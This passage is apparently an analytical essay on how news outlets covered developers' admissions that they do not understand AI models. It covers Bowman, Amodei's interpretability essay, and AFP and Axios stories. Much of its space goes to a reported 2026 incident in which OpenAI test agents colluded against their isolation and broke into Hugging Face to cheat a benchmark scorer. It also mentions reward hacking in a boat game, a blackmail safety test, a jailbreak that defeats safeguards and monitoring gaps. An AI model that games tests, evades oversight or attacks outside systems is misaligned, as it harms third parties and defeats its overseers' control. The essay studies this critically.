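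Briakou and colleagues also tested PaLM's translation on 1,012 sentences from English Wikipedia. With the standard prompt, which just names the two languages, PaLM answered in Bengali only 66.5 per cent of the time. When the researchers added five sample translations to the prompt, it always answered in Bengali. Its score for similarity to a human translation, on a scale of 0 to 100, rose from 27.8 to 47.2. So Manyika was partly right about small amounts of prompting, but the examples mostly got PaLM to use Bengali it had already learned. The results also suggest what was wrong with the phrase "all of Bengali". Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, had asked on Twitter what it meant and how Google had tested it.

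Google could have checked what PaLM had seen before Pichai went on stage, and CBS could have checked the paper before the broadcast. Mitchell suspected that the executives "literally don't understand how it works". According to AIwire (2023), she also accused Google of choosing to remain ignorant of what was in the training data. Bender worried about regulation, arguing that it becomes harder to hold a company responsible for a product's behaviour if executives can present that behaviour as mysterious.

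### What remained unexplained

Post was right that nobody had set out to teach PaLM to translate, and the translations in its training data may not fully account for the ability. Some critics of the CBS claim therefore went too far, including the Daily Beast, which called it "complete BS" and denied that PaLM had taught itself a new skill.

Briakou and colleagues tested this by training smaller models with and without the passages that contained translations. They measured translation into English from French, German, Spanish and Italian, again on a scale of 0 to 100. Without those passages, the score of a model with 1 billion weights fell from 12.5 to 5.1, while that of a model with 8 billion fell only from 24.0 to 22.2. The larger model evidently learned most of its translation ability without them, perhaps by making better use of similarities between the languages. The experiment doesn't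 show how much PaLM, which had 540 billion weights, relied on translated examples for its Bengali, because the small models could hardly translate from languages like Bengali at all. CBS would have had a much better mystery in how a large model connects two languages internally.

Scientific American's *How AI Knows Things No One Told It*, also from 2023, shows how a reporter can establish that a puzzle is real. The philosopher Raphaël Millière gave a version of GPT, the model behind ChatGPT, a short program for calculating the 83rd number in the Fibonacci sequence, where each number is the sum of the two before it. GPT worked out the right answer. To check whether it had simply seen the number online, Millière also asked for it directly, without the program. GPT got it wrong, which suggested that it had not memorised the answer. Millière could only guess how GPT had done the calculation,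 and suggested that it had improvised a kind of working memory from the machinery it uses to interpret words in context.

The same check for an ordinary explanation matters for later reports of models inventing facts or attempting blackmail. The causes of that behavior were still unknown when the stories first appeared. In the Fibonacci case, Millière had ruled out the ordinary explanation before anyone called the result a mystery.

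## Developers' admissions as headlines: Vox in 2023 and AFP in 2025

Unlike Facebook's researchers, who never said that their bots baffled them, Sam Bowman and Dario Amodei have said outright that they do not understand the systems their field builds. In 2023 Bowman was a professor at New York University and a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive. Journalists quoted both men accurately, but each had also written at length about what researchers did and did not know, and much less of that reached readers.

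### Bowman on the podcast and on paper

In July 2023, Unexplainable, Vox's podcast about scientific mysteries, ran an episode titled "The Black Box: Even AI's creators don't understand it". The host, Hassenfeld, also published his interview with Bowman as an article, *Even the scientists who build AI can't tell you how it works* (2023). "We built it, we trained it, but we don't know what it's doing," Bowman told him.

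Three months earlier, Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, had surveyed the evidence for eight claims that he thought the developers of these models broadly shared. Several of them came up again in the interview, in looser words:

| | Interview with Vox | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| What the numbers inside a model mean | "No idea what any of it means", with "only the tiniest of exceptions" | As of early 2023, no technique can satisfactorily show what knowledge, reasoning or goals lie behind an output. Coarse tests can detect a few kinds of information |
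| Steering a model | No reliable way to do it; "almost completely through trial and error" | No method can guarantee good behaviour in every plausible situation, but developers have "a good degree of control" over the values a model expresses |
| Predicting the next model | "Some ability to predict some facts", but not what it will be able to do | Developers can predict average performance precisely, but largely not specific skills |

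"No idea what any of it means" is too strong, and the paper describes some exceptions. One group trained a model on lists of moves in a board game, without showing it the board, and found that the model kept an internal record of the position. Other researchers found that models represent colour words in a way that closely matches human colour perception. These findings explain only a small part of what a chatbot does, so Bowman's wider point still holds.

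Bowman was more pessimistic in one passage of the paper than in the interview. Bowman wrote that a model has hundreds of billions of connections, so any precise explanation of its behaviour is "doomed to be too complex for any human to understand". This would make models unknowable only if an explanation had to account for every connection, and people explain the weather without following each molecule of air. In the heading for the passage, Bowman wrote that experts are "not yet able" to interpret these models.

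He thought steering models was becoming both easier and harder. Larger models were better at grasping what developers wanted, but they were also better at recognising when they were being trained, so they might learn to behave well only then. In the interview he compared the process to clipping a hedge into a decorative shape without knowing any plant biology. The comparison illustrates a lack of understanding better than a lack of control, because a gardener can get quite close to the right shape without that knowledge.

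The paper is most precise about what developers can and can't predict. OpenAI forecast a key measure of GPT-4's overall performance from small models that together took about 0.1 per cent of the final model's resources. But researchers discovered only several months after GPT-3's public release that it could solve harder problems by writing out its reasoning. Bowman therefore describes a company that trains a bigger model as "buying a mystery box", because it can be confident of getting something valuable but doesn't know what. The description of Pushkin's *The Mystery at the Heart of ChatGPT* (2023), an earlier podcast interview about the same paper, included the line "Nobody really understands what they can do", which fits this point better than Vox's headlines do.

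Vox's headlines also made it unclear who was speaking. Much of the interview was about ChatGPT, which OpenAI makes, but Bowman worked for a rival, Anthropic, and by "we" he meant the field. He would presumably have said the same about Anthropic's models, but outsiders struggle to understand ChatGPT partly because OpenAI doesn't let other companies' researchers inspect the weights.

Preaching Today later used Bowman's words in *Scientists Created Something Beyond Their Control*, a sermon illustration that introduces him with the claim that the creators of these systems "have no idea how they work". The title greatly overstates his point that developers could not steer models reliably.

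Vox treated control as a separate question from understanding in its second episode, a week after the first. According to Podchaser's transcript, *The Black Box* (2023), Hassenfeld told listeners that "understanding isn't necessary for technology", since engineers don't always know exactly how their inventions work when they first design them. He thought AI was different because researchers often can't predict what it will do or steer it very well.

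Amodei's main example was easy to explain, however. When he worked at OpenAI, he had an AI teach itself to play a boat-racing video game. The boat never finished the course but circled in a lagoon, on fire and crashing into other boats, while its score kept rising. Amodei found that the game gave points for collecting power-ups and none for finishing first, and that the power-ups in the lagoon reappeared every few seconds. As with Facebook's bots, the reward explained the behaviour, and nobody had to examine the model's weights. The problem was a badly chosen goal, which people can set even for a system they fully understand.

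### Amodei's essay

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, published in April 2025, Amodei argued that researchers must learn to read the inner workings of AI models before the models become overwhelmingly powerful, and that they now had a real chance of doing so. Near the top he wrote that outsiders tend to find it surprising, even alarming, that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He called this "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". Knight had made nearly the same claim in 2017. Pomerleau's swerving Humvee and Thompson's circuit are counterexamples to both claims, although Amodei's "essentially" allows for some exceptions.

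A few lines later he wrote, more carefully, that when a model summarises a financial document, developers have no idea "at a specific or precise level" why it chooses certain words over others. In a footnote he added that people understand many things, and sometimes control them, at the level of principles but not in detail. His examples included economies and snowflakes.

Amodei thought many of the risks of AI came from this opacity. Developers cannot rule out that a model has learned to deceive people, and questioning it doesn't settle the matter because a deceptive model could lie. They can find the tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards only by trying them. Opacity also prevents AI from being used for some useful tasks, such as assessing mortgage applications where the law requires an explanation of the decision.

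Amodei admitted that nobody had seen solid evidence of models deceiving people or seeking power in truly real-world situations. He said this was because researchers could not look inside a model and catch it having deceitful thoughts. This argument is awkward because the evidence would be just as thin if there were nothing to catch. Amodei seems to have been aware of the difficulty, since he sympathised both with people who find the theoretical case for these dangers compelling and with those who find it "laughably unconvincing".

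Much of the essay describes progress. Between 2014 and 2020, researchers found neurons in image networks that responded to one recognisable thing, such as a car, and worked out that the car neuron responds to wheels underneath. Language models were harder, because most of their neurons responded to a mix of unrelated concepts. A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each, which researchers call superposition. For example, a model with two neurons could represent three concepts by activating the first neuron for cats, the second for bridges and both for jazz. This works as long as cats and bridges rarely come up together, but it means neither neuron has a single meaning.

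Anthropic and other groups then found that an existing technique, the sparse autoencoder, could pick out many of these combinations. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million features, including one for "genres of music that express discontent". When they strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. If so, the 30 million were at most 3 per cent of the total.

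The newest results were about circuits, groups of features that work together in steps. If a user asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" then activate "Austin". Anthropic had also tried using its interpretability tools to find faults in models. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes in tasks, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with help from the tools.

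Amodei hoped this would lead to an "MRI for AI", a scan with a good chance of revealing a wide range of problems, from a tendency to lie to weak safeguards. He would "bet strongly" on interpretability reaching that point within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Neither would fully explain how a model works, much as an MRI can find a tumour without explaining how the whole body works. He worried that even these advances might come too late, because AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

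To speed up the research, he urged other AI companies to put more resources into it and invited academics, especially neuroscientists, to take part. He wanted governments to make companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release. He did not want governments to require such tests, because the methods were so new that it wasn't clear what a law should require. He also supported limits on chip exports to China, arguing that democracies with a lead of a year or two could use some of that time to get interpretability working before they built the most powerful systems.

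### What AFP kept

On 13 May 2025 AFP published "Inner workings of AI an enigma - even to its creators", by Thomas Urbain. Urbain began by writing that the "greatest human minds" in the field admit that they "do not comprehend how digital minds think". He then quoted the two sentences from Amodei's essay about surprise and alarm and about the history of technology. He also quoted other researchers, including Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who compared fully understanding a large language model to fully understanding the human brain.

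Readers learned that interpretability was a busy field but almost nothing about what it had found. Urbain left out the 30 million features, the Dallas circuit and the exercise with the deliberate flaw, as well as the disclosure rules and the export limits. He wrote that a breakthrough by a US company would be a win for the US in its technological rivalry with China. Amodei instead wanted a lead over China to allow time for the breakthrough.

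The worst mistake was about the date. AFP reported that Amodei was optimistic that "the key to fully deciphering AI will be found within two years". He had written that Anthropic aimed to detect most problems by 2027, and he estimated that the more ambitious scan would take five to ten years. Anyone who relies on the AFP version could conclude in 2027 that he had promised a complete explanation and failed to deliver it. Urbain's next source, Anh Nguyen of Auburn University, was closer to the essay when he agreed that by 2027 researchers could have tools that reliably detect biases and harmful intentions.

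The most useful quotation in the story came from Mark Crovella, a computer scientist at Boston University. "Everything that happens inside the model is fully known to us," he said, and the problem was finding the right way to examine it. Researchers have all the model's numbers but lack an explanation of them. This distinction would have made the headline much clearer, but it appeared more than halfway down the story.

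Japan Today, the Standard in Kenya and ABS-CBN in the Philippines all ran AFP's text under its original headline. The aggregator Ground News grouped 60 articles with AFP's, including rewrites, translations and some commentary. Ground News's own summary was more accurate than the original in two respects. It said the researchers admitted they did not "fully" understand their models, and it applied the 2027 date to detecting biases and harmful intentions.

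Some editors cut the text heavily. China Daily's *Inner workings of AI an enigma even to its creators* (2025) ran in print as three paragraphs on page 10, containing only the opening sentence and the two quotations from Amodei. It gave no indication that anyone was working on the problem. A longer online version kept Crovella's remark and the mistaken two-year claim but cut Nguyen's more accurate one. A month later, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) made the same admission its main subject.

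### Who gains from the admission

Critics have long suspected that AI companies benefit from admitting that they don't understand their own products. In early 2023 Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote on Twitter that the "blackboxness" of neural networks was "vastly exaggerated". According to Axios' *AI's scariest mystery* (2023), he said researchers had "fantastic tools" for reverse engineering them and that the real barriers were cultural and political. In his view, people in the field think building things is cooler than understanding them, and funding goes to companies instead of research on AI's effects on society.

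Narayanan was probably too optimistic about the tools. That April, Bowman called them weak and warned that methods that seemed to give insight into a language model had often turned out to be "severely misleading". But Amodei's essay supports Narayanan's view of the barriers. Amodei complained that interpretability gets less attention than the constant stream of new models and sometimes meets resistance in universities. If he and Narayanan are right, the companies' ignorance is partly a result of their own priorities, and a story that treats it as a natural mystery understates their responsibility.

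In *Enchanted Determinism* (2020), Campolo and Crawford raised a different objection. They accepted that experts can't fully explain why deep learning works so well, but they worried about people combining this mystery with claims of superhuman accuracy. The combination makes a system seem almost magical and its verdicts hard to challenge, and it lets the system's makers respond to any harm by saying they couldn't have known.

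One of their examples is a 2018 study in which two Stanford researchers, Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski, tried to infer people's sexual orientation from photographs on a dating website. A neural network turned each face into 4,096 scores, and a simpler statistical model guessed the person's orientation from those scores. It was right 81 per cent of the time for men and 71 per cent for women, compared with 61 and 54 per cent for human judges. Wang and Kosinski concluded that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive. Campolo and Crawford replied that an accuracy figure had replaced an explanation. The explanation matters because people choose how they look in a dating profile, so the network could have been detecting something other than the shape of their faces.

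Later critics have focused more on marketing and the law. *Any Sufficiently Transparent Magic* (2024) argues that hype lets AI's promoters claim to have built something "of great power" over which they have "no responsibility or control". *Smoke & Mirrors* (Thomasen and Kellen, 2025), published in a legal journal, takes up the idea of enchanted determinism and describes how talk of magic obscures developers' responsibility.

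This criticism fits Amodei better than Bowman, who said that models were unreliable as well as mysterious. Amodei expects AI of enormous power and says that nobody knows how it works. His essay also served Anthropic's interests in other ways. He wrote openly that the company would try to turn interpretability into "a unique advantage" in industries that need explanations, and export limits would hold back its Chinese competitors. VentureBeat's *The interpretable AI playbook* presented the research as part of what sets Anthropic apart from its rivals.

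Academics also say that AI models are poorly understood, and the claim can still be true even if it benefits AI companies. Ellie Pavlick of Brown University told Scientific American that it seemed "ridiculous" to try to make models better or safer without understanding how they work. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard compared them in Quanta Magazine to a tomato plant, which a gardener can water and weed without knowing how it works. The philosopher Stephen Cave told Radiolab (2025) that "we don't really know what they are". Academics are not entirely separate from the industry. Bowman had jobs in both, and Amodei thanked Wattenberg for comments on his essay. Researchers also have some interest in the problem they study being a deep one, but none of this gives them a reason to excuse a company's product.

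A company that has publicly admitted it can't predict what its model will do can hardly claim later that nobody could have foreseen trouble. The admission also gives lawmakers a reason to step in. Bowman's paper called for increasingly strict standards of safety and oversight, and in Vox's second episode the reporter Kelsey Piper wanted new regulatory incentives in place before "a horrible disaster".

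Some people in the industry have denied the problem. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, told a US Senate forum that developers do understand their models, then acknowledged under questioning that this wasn't true. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed a statement from the firm making the same claim, said he "hadn't proofread" it. Both accounts come from *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book that argues against building superintelligence, which gives the site's writers a reason to stress experts' ignorance.

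Amodei's proposals were mild and suited a company that already published its safety policies, but he wanted the law to make every leading developer show how it tests its models. AFP reported that he did not understand his company's AI without mentioning that he had asked for this requirement.

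## Three Axios stories on the same claim, 2023 to 2026

The American news site Axios has built three stories around the claim that even AI's creators don't understand it. Scott Rosenberg, its managing editor for technology, wrote *AI's scariest mystery* in July 2023. *The scariest AI reality* (June 2025) and *AI creators race to understand their creations* (September 2026) appeared in Behind the Curtain, a column by two of the site's founders, Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen. Axios writes in short bullet points under stock labels such as "Why it matters" and "The other side", which makes the stories easy to compare.

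### 2023: randomness mistaken for opacity

In a 2023 Axios story, Rosenberg made the fairly modest claim that the people who build AI "often can't predict or explain their systems' behavior". He first cited Alex Karp, chief executive of the data company Palantir, who had written in the New York Times that even the builders of AI models aren't clear about how or why the models work.

Rosenberg's own explanation was muddled. He wrote that older software always gives the same output for the same input, while a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time. He blamed this "element of randomness", which he said involved up to trillions of variables, for the difficulty of working out how a model reaches an answer. But the randomness and the difficulty have different sources. The network gives every possible next word a probability, and a short piece of ordinary code then draws one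 at random. The trillions of variables are presumably the weights, which stay the same from one answer to the next.

Developers control the draw with a setting called temperature, which Rosenberg also mentioned. If the network gives "cat" a probability of 80 per cent and "dog" 20 per cent, the code draws with those odds at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, it squares both probabilities and rescales them to total 100 per cent, which makes the odds 94 to 6. At 2, it takes square roots before rescaling, which makes the odds 67 to 33. At zero, it always picks "cat".

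Developers understand this step completely and can switch it off. The chatbot will then give nearly the same answer every time, but that doesn't help explain why the network preferred "cat". Deep Patient's makers couldn't explain its scores either, even though a trained system of that kind gives the same record the same score each time.

The story included one real puzzle about randomness. The mathematician Stephen Wolfram had observed that a model writes flat, repetitive essays if it always uses the top-ranked word, and more interesting ones if it sometimes uses a lower-ranked word. He called this "voodoo" because nobody had a scientific explanation for it. But an engineer could work out why randomness helps and still be unable to explain any particular answer.

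Under "The other side", Rosenberg reported that some experts considered "we don't understand AI" a self-serving myth, and quoted Narayanan's objection that people vastly exaggerate how opaque neural networks are. He ended by calling it an open question whether AI makers would find better explanations over time. A reader could conclude that experts disagreed and that the problem might be temporary.

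### 2025: an "indisputable" truth

Two years later VandeHei and Allen cited Rosenberg's story and called its message "more true than ever", but left out the other side. Their Axios column opened with the "wildest, scariest, indisputable truth" that AI companies "don't know exactly why or how" their language models work. The word "exactly" makes this claim defensible. Two sentences later they dropped it and wrote that the companies "don't know why their machines do what they do". By the end, they wrote that "no one knows why" models invent facts and threaten people.

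The columnists justified "indisputable" by saying that no AI company disputes the claim. They quoted Amodei's essay and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had told a summit in Geneva in 2024 that "we certainly have not solved interpretability". These are good sources for what the companies believe, but they don't show that independent experts agree, and Narayanan had disagreed on the same website. The only sceptical item, labelled "Reality check", was an Apple paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, which found that advanced models fail completely on problems beyond a certain complexity. That is evidence about how capable the models are, and it doesn't show whether developers understand them.

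"More true than ever" is also doubtful. Amodei's essay, published two months earlier, described much that researchers had learned since Rosenberg's story. VandeHei and Allen covered this progress only through one sentence in a statement from Anthropic and a link to one of the company's papers. They may have meant that models were improving faster than explanations of them, which is plausible, but they presented no evidence for it.

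Axios asked ChatGPT to describe the problem, and a person at OpenAI confirmed that its answer was accurate. The answer included two quotations that ChatGPT attributed to OpenAI. ChatGPT can't inspect its own weights, so it is a secondary source on this subject.

In the first, OpenAI's researchers "bluntly" admitted that they had "not yet developed human-understandable explanations" for why a model produces particular outputs. ChatGPT named no document, and a search finds no OpenAI publication containing those words. The nearest match is OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, which calls understanding of how models work internally "still very limited". The sense is similar, so ChatGPT may have put quotation marks around a paraphrase. But the paper also shows that OpenAI had started to develop readable explanations. Its researchers used GPT-4 to write one for every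 neuron in an older model, GPT-2, though they described the explanations as imperfect, and explaining a neuron is much easier than explaining an answer.

According to ChatGPT, the second quotation was OpenAI's admission that "more research is needed" to understand why some versions of GPT-4 made up more facts after a change to the model's architecture. The quotation almost certainly comes from the safety document that OpenAI (2025) published with two much later models, o3 and o4-mini. The passage compares them with o1, another later model. It isn't about GPT-4 and doesn't mention a change of architecture. The document contained this wording before the column came out, since the programmer Simon Willison (2025) copied it to his blog five days after the document's release.

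On a test of questions about people, o3 was right 59 per cent of the time and made something up 33 per cent of the time, compared with 47 and 16 per cent for o1. OpenAI had a partial explanation: o3 makes more claims overall, so it gets more right and more wrong. The figures fit this explanation. If both rates are shares of all the questions, as they appear to be, o1 gave neither a right answer nor an invented one 37 per cent of the time, and o3 only 8 per cent. OpenAI expected o4-mini to do worse than either, because smaller models know less. OpenAI did admit to not knowing something, but only the full cause of one difference between two models.

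VandeHei and Allen warned in the same column that chatbots make things up. They then printed a chatbot's account of OpenAI's research in which one quotation has no known source and another is attached to the wrong model. OpenAI's check evidently missed both problems. Neither mistake makes the column's main point false, and a reporter could have supported that point with OpenAI's published words.

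### 2026: the word "because"

The third story came out the day after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Axios wrote that leading AI developers, by their own admission, "can't fully control their AI because they don't fully understand it". VandeHei and Allen were more careful than in 2025, keeping "fully" in both halves of the sentence. But they also added "because", and nobody they quoted had said that incomplete understanding was the cause of incomplete control.

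Altman had written that "no one fully understands the consequences" of increasingly capable AI, a remark more about society than about the inside of a model. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, told them that developers can't design a model's specific behaviours as they would with traditional software, and that "you're sort of growing it". Evan Hubinger of Anthropic came closest to saying that developers lacked full control because they didn't understand their models. He had written that checking models for hidden faults was getting "really hard", and that keeping up would require new techniques, perhaps based on interpretability. But he was describing a problem with inspection, and didn't say that a lack of understanding was why developers lacked full control.

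The column reported that every leading AI company now has a team trying to work out what its own models are doing. VandeHei and Allen wrote that "never in the history of industry or inventions" had companies created whole divisions for such a purpose. Knight made a similar claim to novelty in 2017, as did Amodei in 2025. This one is also shaky, because drug companies employ scientists to study how medicines they already sell work in the body. The column did explain what the teams were trying to do. Google DeepMind, for example, had released a set of tools that it called a "microscope", meant to find discrepancies between the reasoning a model communicates and its internal state. But the column didn't report anything that a team had found.

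### What was mysterious about the Hugging Face attack

The column's main example was from July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Agents are models that carry out long tasks on their own. VandeHei and Allen wrote that the agents had a "coding benchmark" to solve and targeted an outside company "instead". The benchmark in fact tested hacking skill, and the agents attacked Hugging Face as part of an effort to cheat on it.

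A detailed account had been available for nine days. OpenAI had invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood to investigate. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) explained that many of the tasks were impossible to solve in the required way. The benchmark's makers put the share at 30 to 40 per cent. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat and found a way to contact one another, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them shared messages and about 700 joined the attack.

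By then the agents could already produce the right answers by cheating. But they expected an automatic scorer to read the record of their work and disqualify them, so they hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how the scorer worked. OpenAI wasn't actually using a scorer that read those records, and the agents could have received full marks just by submitting the answers.

Investigators know this because the agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked. Axios quoted one agent that noted that the attack was "outside intended scope", that its task was impossible and that its peers were attacking anyway, then concluded, "We should continue." Wijk and colleagues also had an AI model sort the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as having shown interest in the scorer, though the investigators didn't have time to check the sorting carefully. As with Amodei's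 burning boat, a badly designed test and the pursuit of a score explain much of the behavior, and investigators could see this without decoding any weights.

The investigation didn't cover how training had given the agents this tendency. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* offers part of an answer. One of its lessons is that persistence is valuable in a model but can amplify misalignment, the pursuit of goals its developers didn't intend. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out some of what led to its decision. One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed away, while more than 90 per cent of those active on the message board at the height of the attack took part. The investigators didn't establish why that agent acted differently.

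VandeHei and Allen also reported that the investigators had to delegate much of their analysis to unreliable AI agents. That is true, and arguably more worrying than they made it sound, because the analysis relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Wijk and colleagues said they couldn't rule out that it had misled them. But the investigators needed the help because there was too much for three people to read in six days: about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. The length of the transcripts doesn't mean they were hard to understand.

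The loss of control was real, and much of it was a failure of ordinary security. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reported that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened, because its monitoring failed to alert the staff running the test. The agents also lacked the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products. Axios' own *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) had quoted the company's admission that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A deeper understanding of the models might have revealed their tendency to cheat before the test began, so the column's "because" has some basis. But OpenAI could have stopped the attack sooner by watching what the agents did and reading what they wrote.

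That may become harder. On the same day as the column, Mills (2026) reported in the Axios story *AI models are becoming unknowable* that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models, which OpenAI said was unintentional. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that monitoring models' thoughts would keep getting harder. If the agents in July had written less, the investigators would have had much less evidence. This is a better reason for concern than anything in the main column, but it doesn't justify the word "unknowable". Researchers would still have the weights, and they are developing interpretability tools partly for models whose written reasoning is missing or misleading.

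### The September story in Arabic and Spanish

Within hours, the Emirati newspaper Emarat Al Youm published a summary in Arabic, *مطورو الذكاء الاصطناعي يجهلون كيف تفكر نماذجهم* (2026), whose headline means "AI developers don't know how their models think". VandeHei and Allen had written that developers don't know "exactly" how. They had also presented the creation of the research teams as unprecedented, which became an "unprecedented technical crisis" facing the whole industry in the summary. They had described developers as unsure what their AI was "truly capable of" when it worked alone, but in the summary developers admitted that they couldn't predict its decisions.

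The summary's most misleading change was to the order of events. Emarat Al Youm reported that the Hugging Face attack and related developments had pushed Anthropic and Google DeepMind to set up research teams and build their microscopes. But DeepMind had released its tools seven months before the attack, and Anthropic had been studying its models' workings for years. A reader would mistake a long-running research field for an emergency response. The newspaper also wrote that OpenAI's software had strayed from its task by itself but left out the agents' written reasoning, which made the incident look more mysterious than it had in English. The summary handled control inconsistently. It dropped the sentence containing "because", but added controlling models' course to Hubinger's warning about checking them.

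The next day El Clarín de Chile ran Leopoldo Lavín's opinion column *La caja negra de la IA* (2026), which drew on both Axios stories. Lavín kept the qualifications in the text, writing that developers don't "completely" understand their AI, but the full headline omitted them in its question about who controls "those who don't know what they have created". He also kept the agent's stated reason for continuing the attack. He wondered whether the episode was science fiction, a programmed conspiracy or a real failure of alignment, and suggested, without offering evidence, that the humans in charge might be letting such things happen on purpose.

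Lavín's Spanish version slightly changed Pachocki's remark about monitoring. He wrote that it would be increasingly difficult to "controlar" the models' internal processes, using a verb that can mean either "check" or "control". His next sentence used "vigilar", to keep watch, so he probably meant "check", but a reader could easily take it as "control". His main question was why companies that need researchers to find out what their own creation is doing should alone decide how far to take it. That question doesn't depend on the models being unknowable, or even on anyone having lost control of them.

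### How the step to control changed

The three Axios stories differ most in how they treat disagreement and in how they link the lack of an explanation for AI models' behavior to a lack of control over the models.

| | July 2023 | June 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Developers "often can't predict or explain" what their systems do | Companies "don't know exactly why or how" their models work | Developers "can't fully control" AI because they don't fully understand it |
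| Main evidence | Karp, Wolfram and a new paper on defeating safeguards | Company leaders, ChatGPT and a safety test in which Claude attempted blackmail | The Hugging Face attack, company statements and a researcher at Redwood |
| Dissent from the claim | Narayanan and unnamed critics | None | None |
| Step to control | Safeguards won't hold if nobody can predict a model's responses | Models might go rogue because nobody fully understands them; companies say full understanding isn't necessary | Presented as something developers admit |

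Rosenberg had the most direct evidence for his version of the step. Four researchers had just shown that adding some text to a request could defeat the main chatbots' safeguards and get them to explain how to make a bomb. The researchers wrote that it was "possible" that the nature of these models made such attacks inevitable. Rosenberg went further and concluded that "you can't build guardrails that will hold".

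In 2025 VandeHei and Allen gave the main objection to the step only one line, writing that AI companies "argue you don't need to fully understand a technology to tame or trust it". They didn't name anyone who argued this or examine whether it was right. The argument was gone from the September 2026 column, in which the developers were admitting more or less the opposite. Perhaps the companies had changed their minds after the July attack, but the column quoted no one who said so.

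## Behaviour first reported as unexplained: hallucination and blackmail

Axios told readers in June 2025 that "no one knows why" AI models invent facts and threaten people. In April, OpenAI's new models o3 and o4-mini had made up facts more often than an older one, and in May, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had threatened to blackmail an engineer in a safety test. Researchers at both companies have since published explanations. Anthropic's deals directly with the blackmail. OpenAI's explains why models in general make things up, but not why o3 did so more often than the older model.

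### More answers, right and wrong

Researchers call a plausible but false statement by a language model a hallucination. The figures behind the April headlines came from the two models' system card, a safety document. OpenAI used PersonQA, a set of questions about people, and SimpleQA, a set of about four thousand short questions on many subjects.

| | o1 (older) | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
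| PersonQA: right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA: made up | 16% | 33% | 48% |
| SimpleQA: right | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA: made up | 44% | 51% | 79% |

PC Gamer's headline *ChatGPT's hallucination problem is getting worse according to OpenAI's own tests* ended "and nobody understands why". The article repeated the rates of made-up answers from the New York Times but didn't give the rates of correct ones. It also left out OpenAI's partial explanation, that o3 attempts more answers. Willison doubted that the PersonQA result was interesting enough for "dozens of headlines", and noted that OpenAI had apparently published no further details of that test.

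The SimpleQA results also fit OpenAI's explanation. The rates of right and wrong answers for o3 add up to 100 per cent, so it seems to have tried every question, while o1 skipped 9 per cent. Compared with o1, o3's rate of right answers was 2 percentage points higher and its rate of wrong answers was 7 points higher. On PersonQA, it gave 12 more right answers for every 17 more wrong ones. It seems that o3 guessed where o1 declined to answer, but these results don't show why.

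### Why language models guess

In September 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that pre-training makes some false statements almost unavoidable, and that the tests developers care about then reward models for guessing.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" uses the birthday of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, as its first example. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for the date and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

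A model that has seen enough text rarely misspells a word, because spelling follows patterns. No pattern links people to their birthdays, so a model can learn what a sentence about a birthday looks like without being able to work out the date. Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how often a model will get such facts wrong. A birdwatcher who has seen many of the species in a wood only once has probably missed plenty of others. Similarly, if 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, one should expect a model fresh from pre-training to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

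They also prove a more general result, that a model's error rate when it writes statements is at least about twice its error rate when it judges whether statements are valid. The researchers measure the model's judgement with a quiz of valid and false statements in equal numbers. The model can take the quiz without extra training, because it already gives every statement a probability. It counts as judging a statement valid if that probability is higher than one divided by the number of false statements. If it misjudges 10 per cent of the statements in the quiz, at least about 20 per cent of what it writes will be false.

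The exact formula subtracts two corrections from that figure. One is small when false answers far outnumber valid ones, as with birthdays, where 364 dates are wrong for each right one. The other is small when the model's probabilities match how often things occur in its training text, which pre-training encourages. Hallucination isn't inevitable, since a model that always replied "I don't know" would never hallucinate, but such a model would be useless at predicting text.

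Other errors occur because models receive words in chunks rather than as individual letters. In ten attempts, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", which it receives as something like D, EEP, SEE and K. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out first and correctly counted one.

After pre-training, developers could train a model to answer "I don't know" rather than guess, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so it scored the same as a wrong answer.

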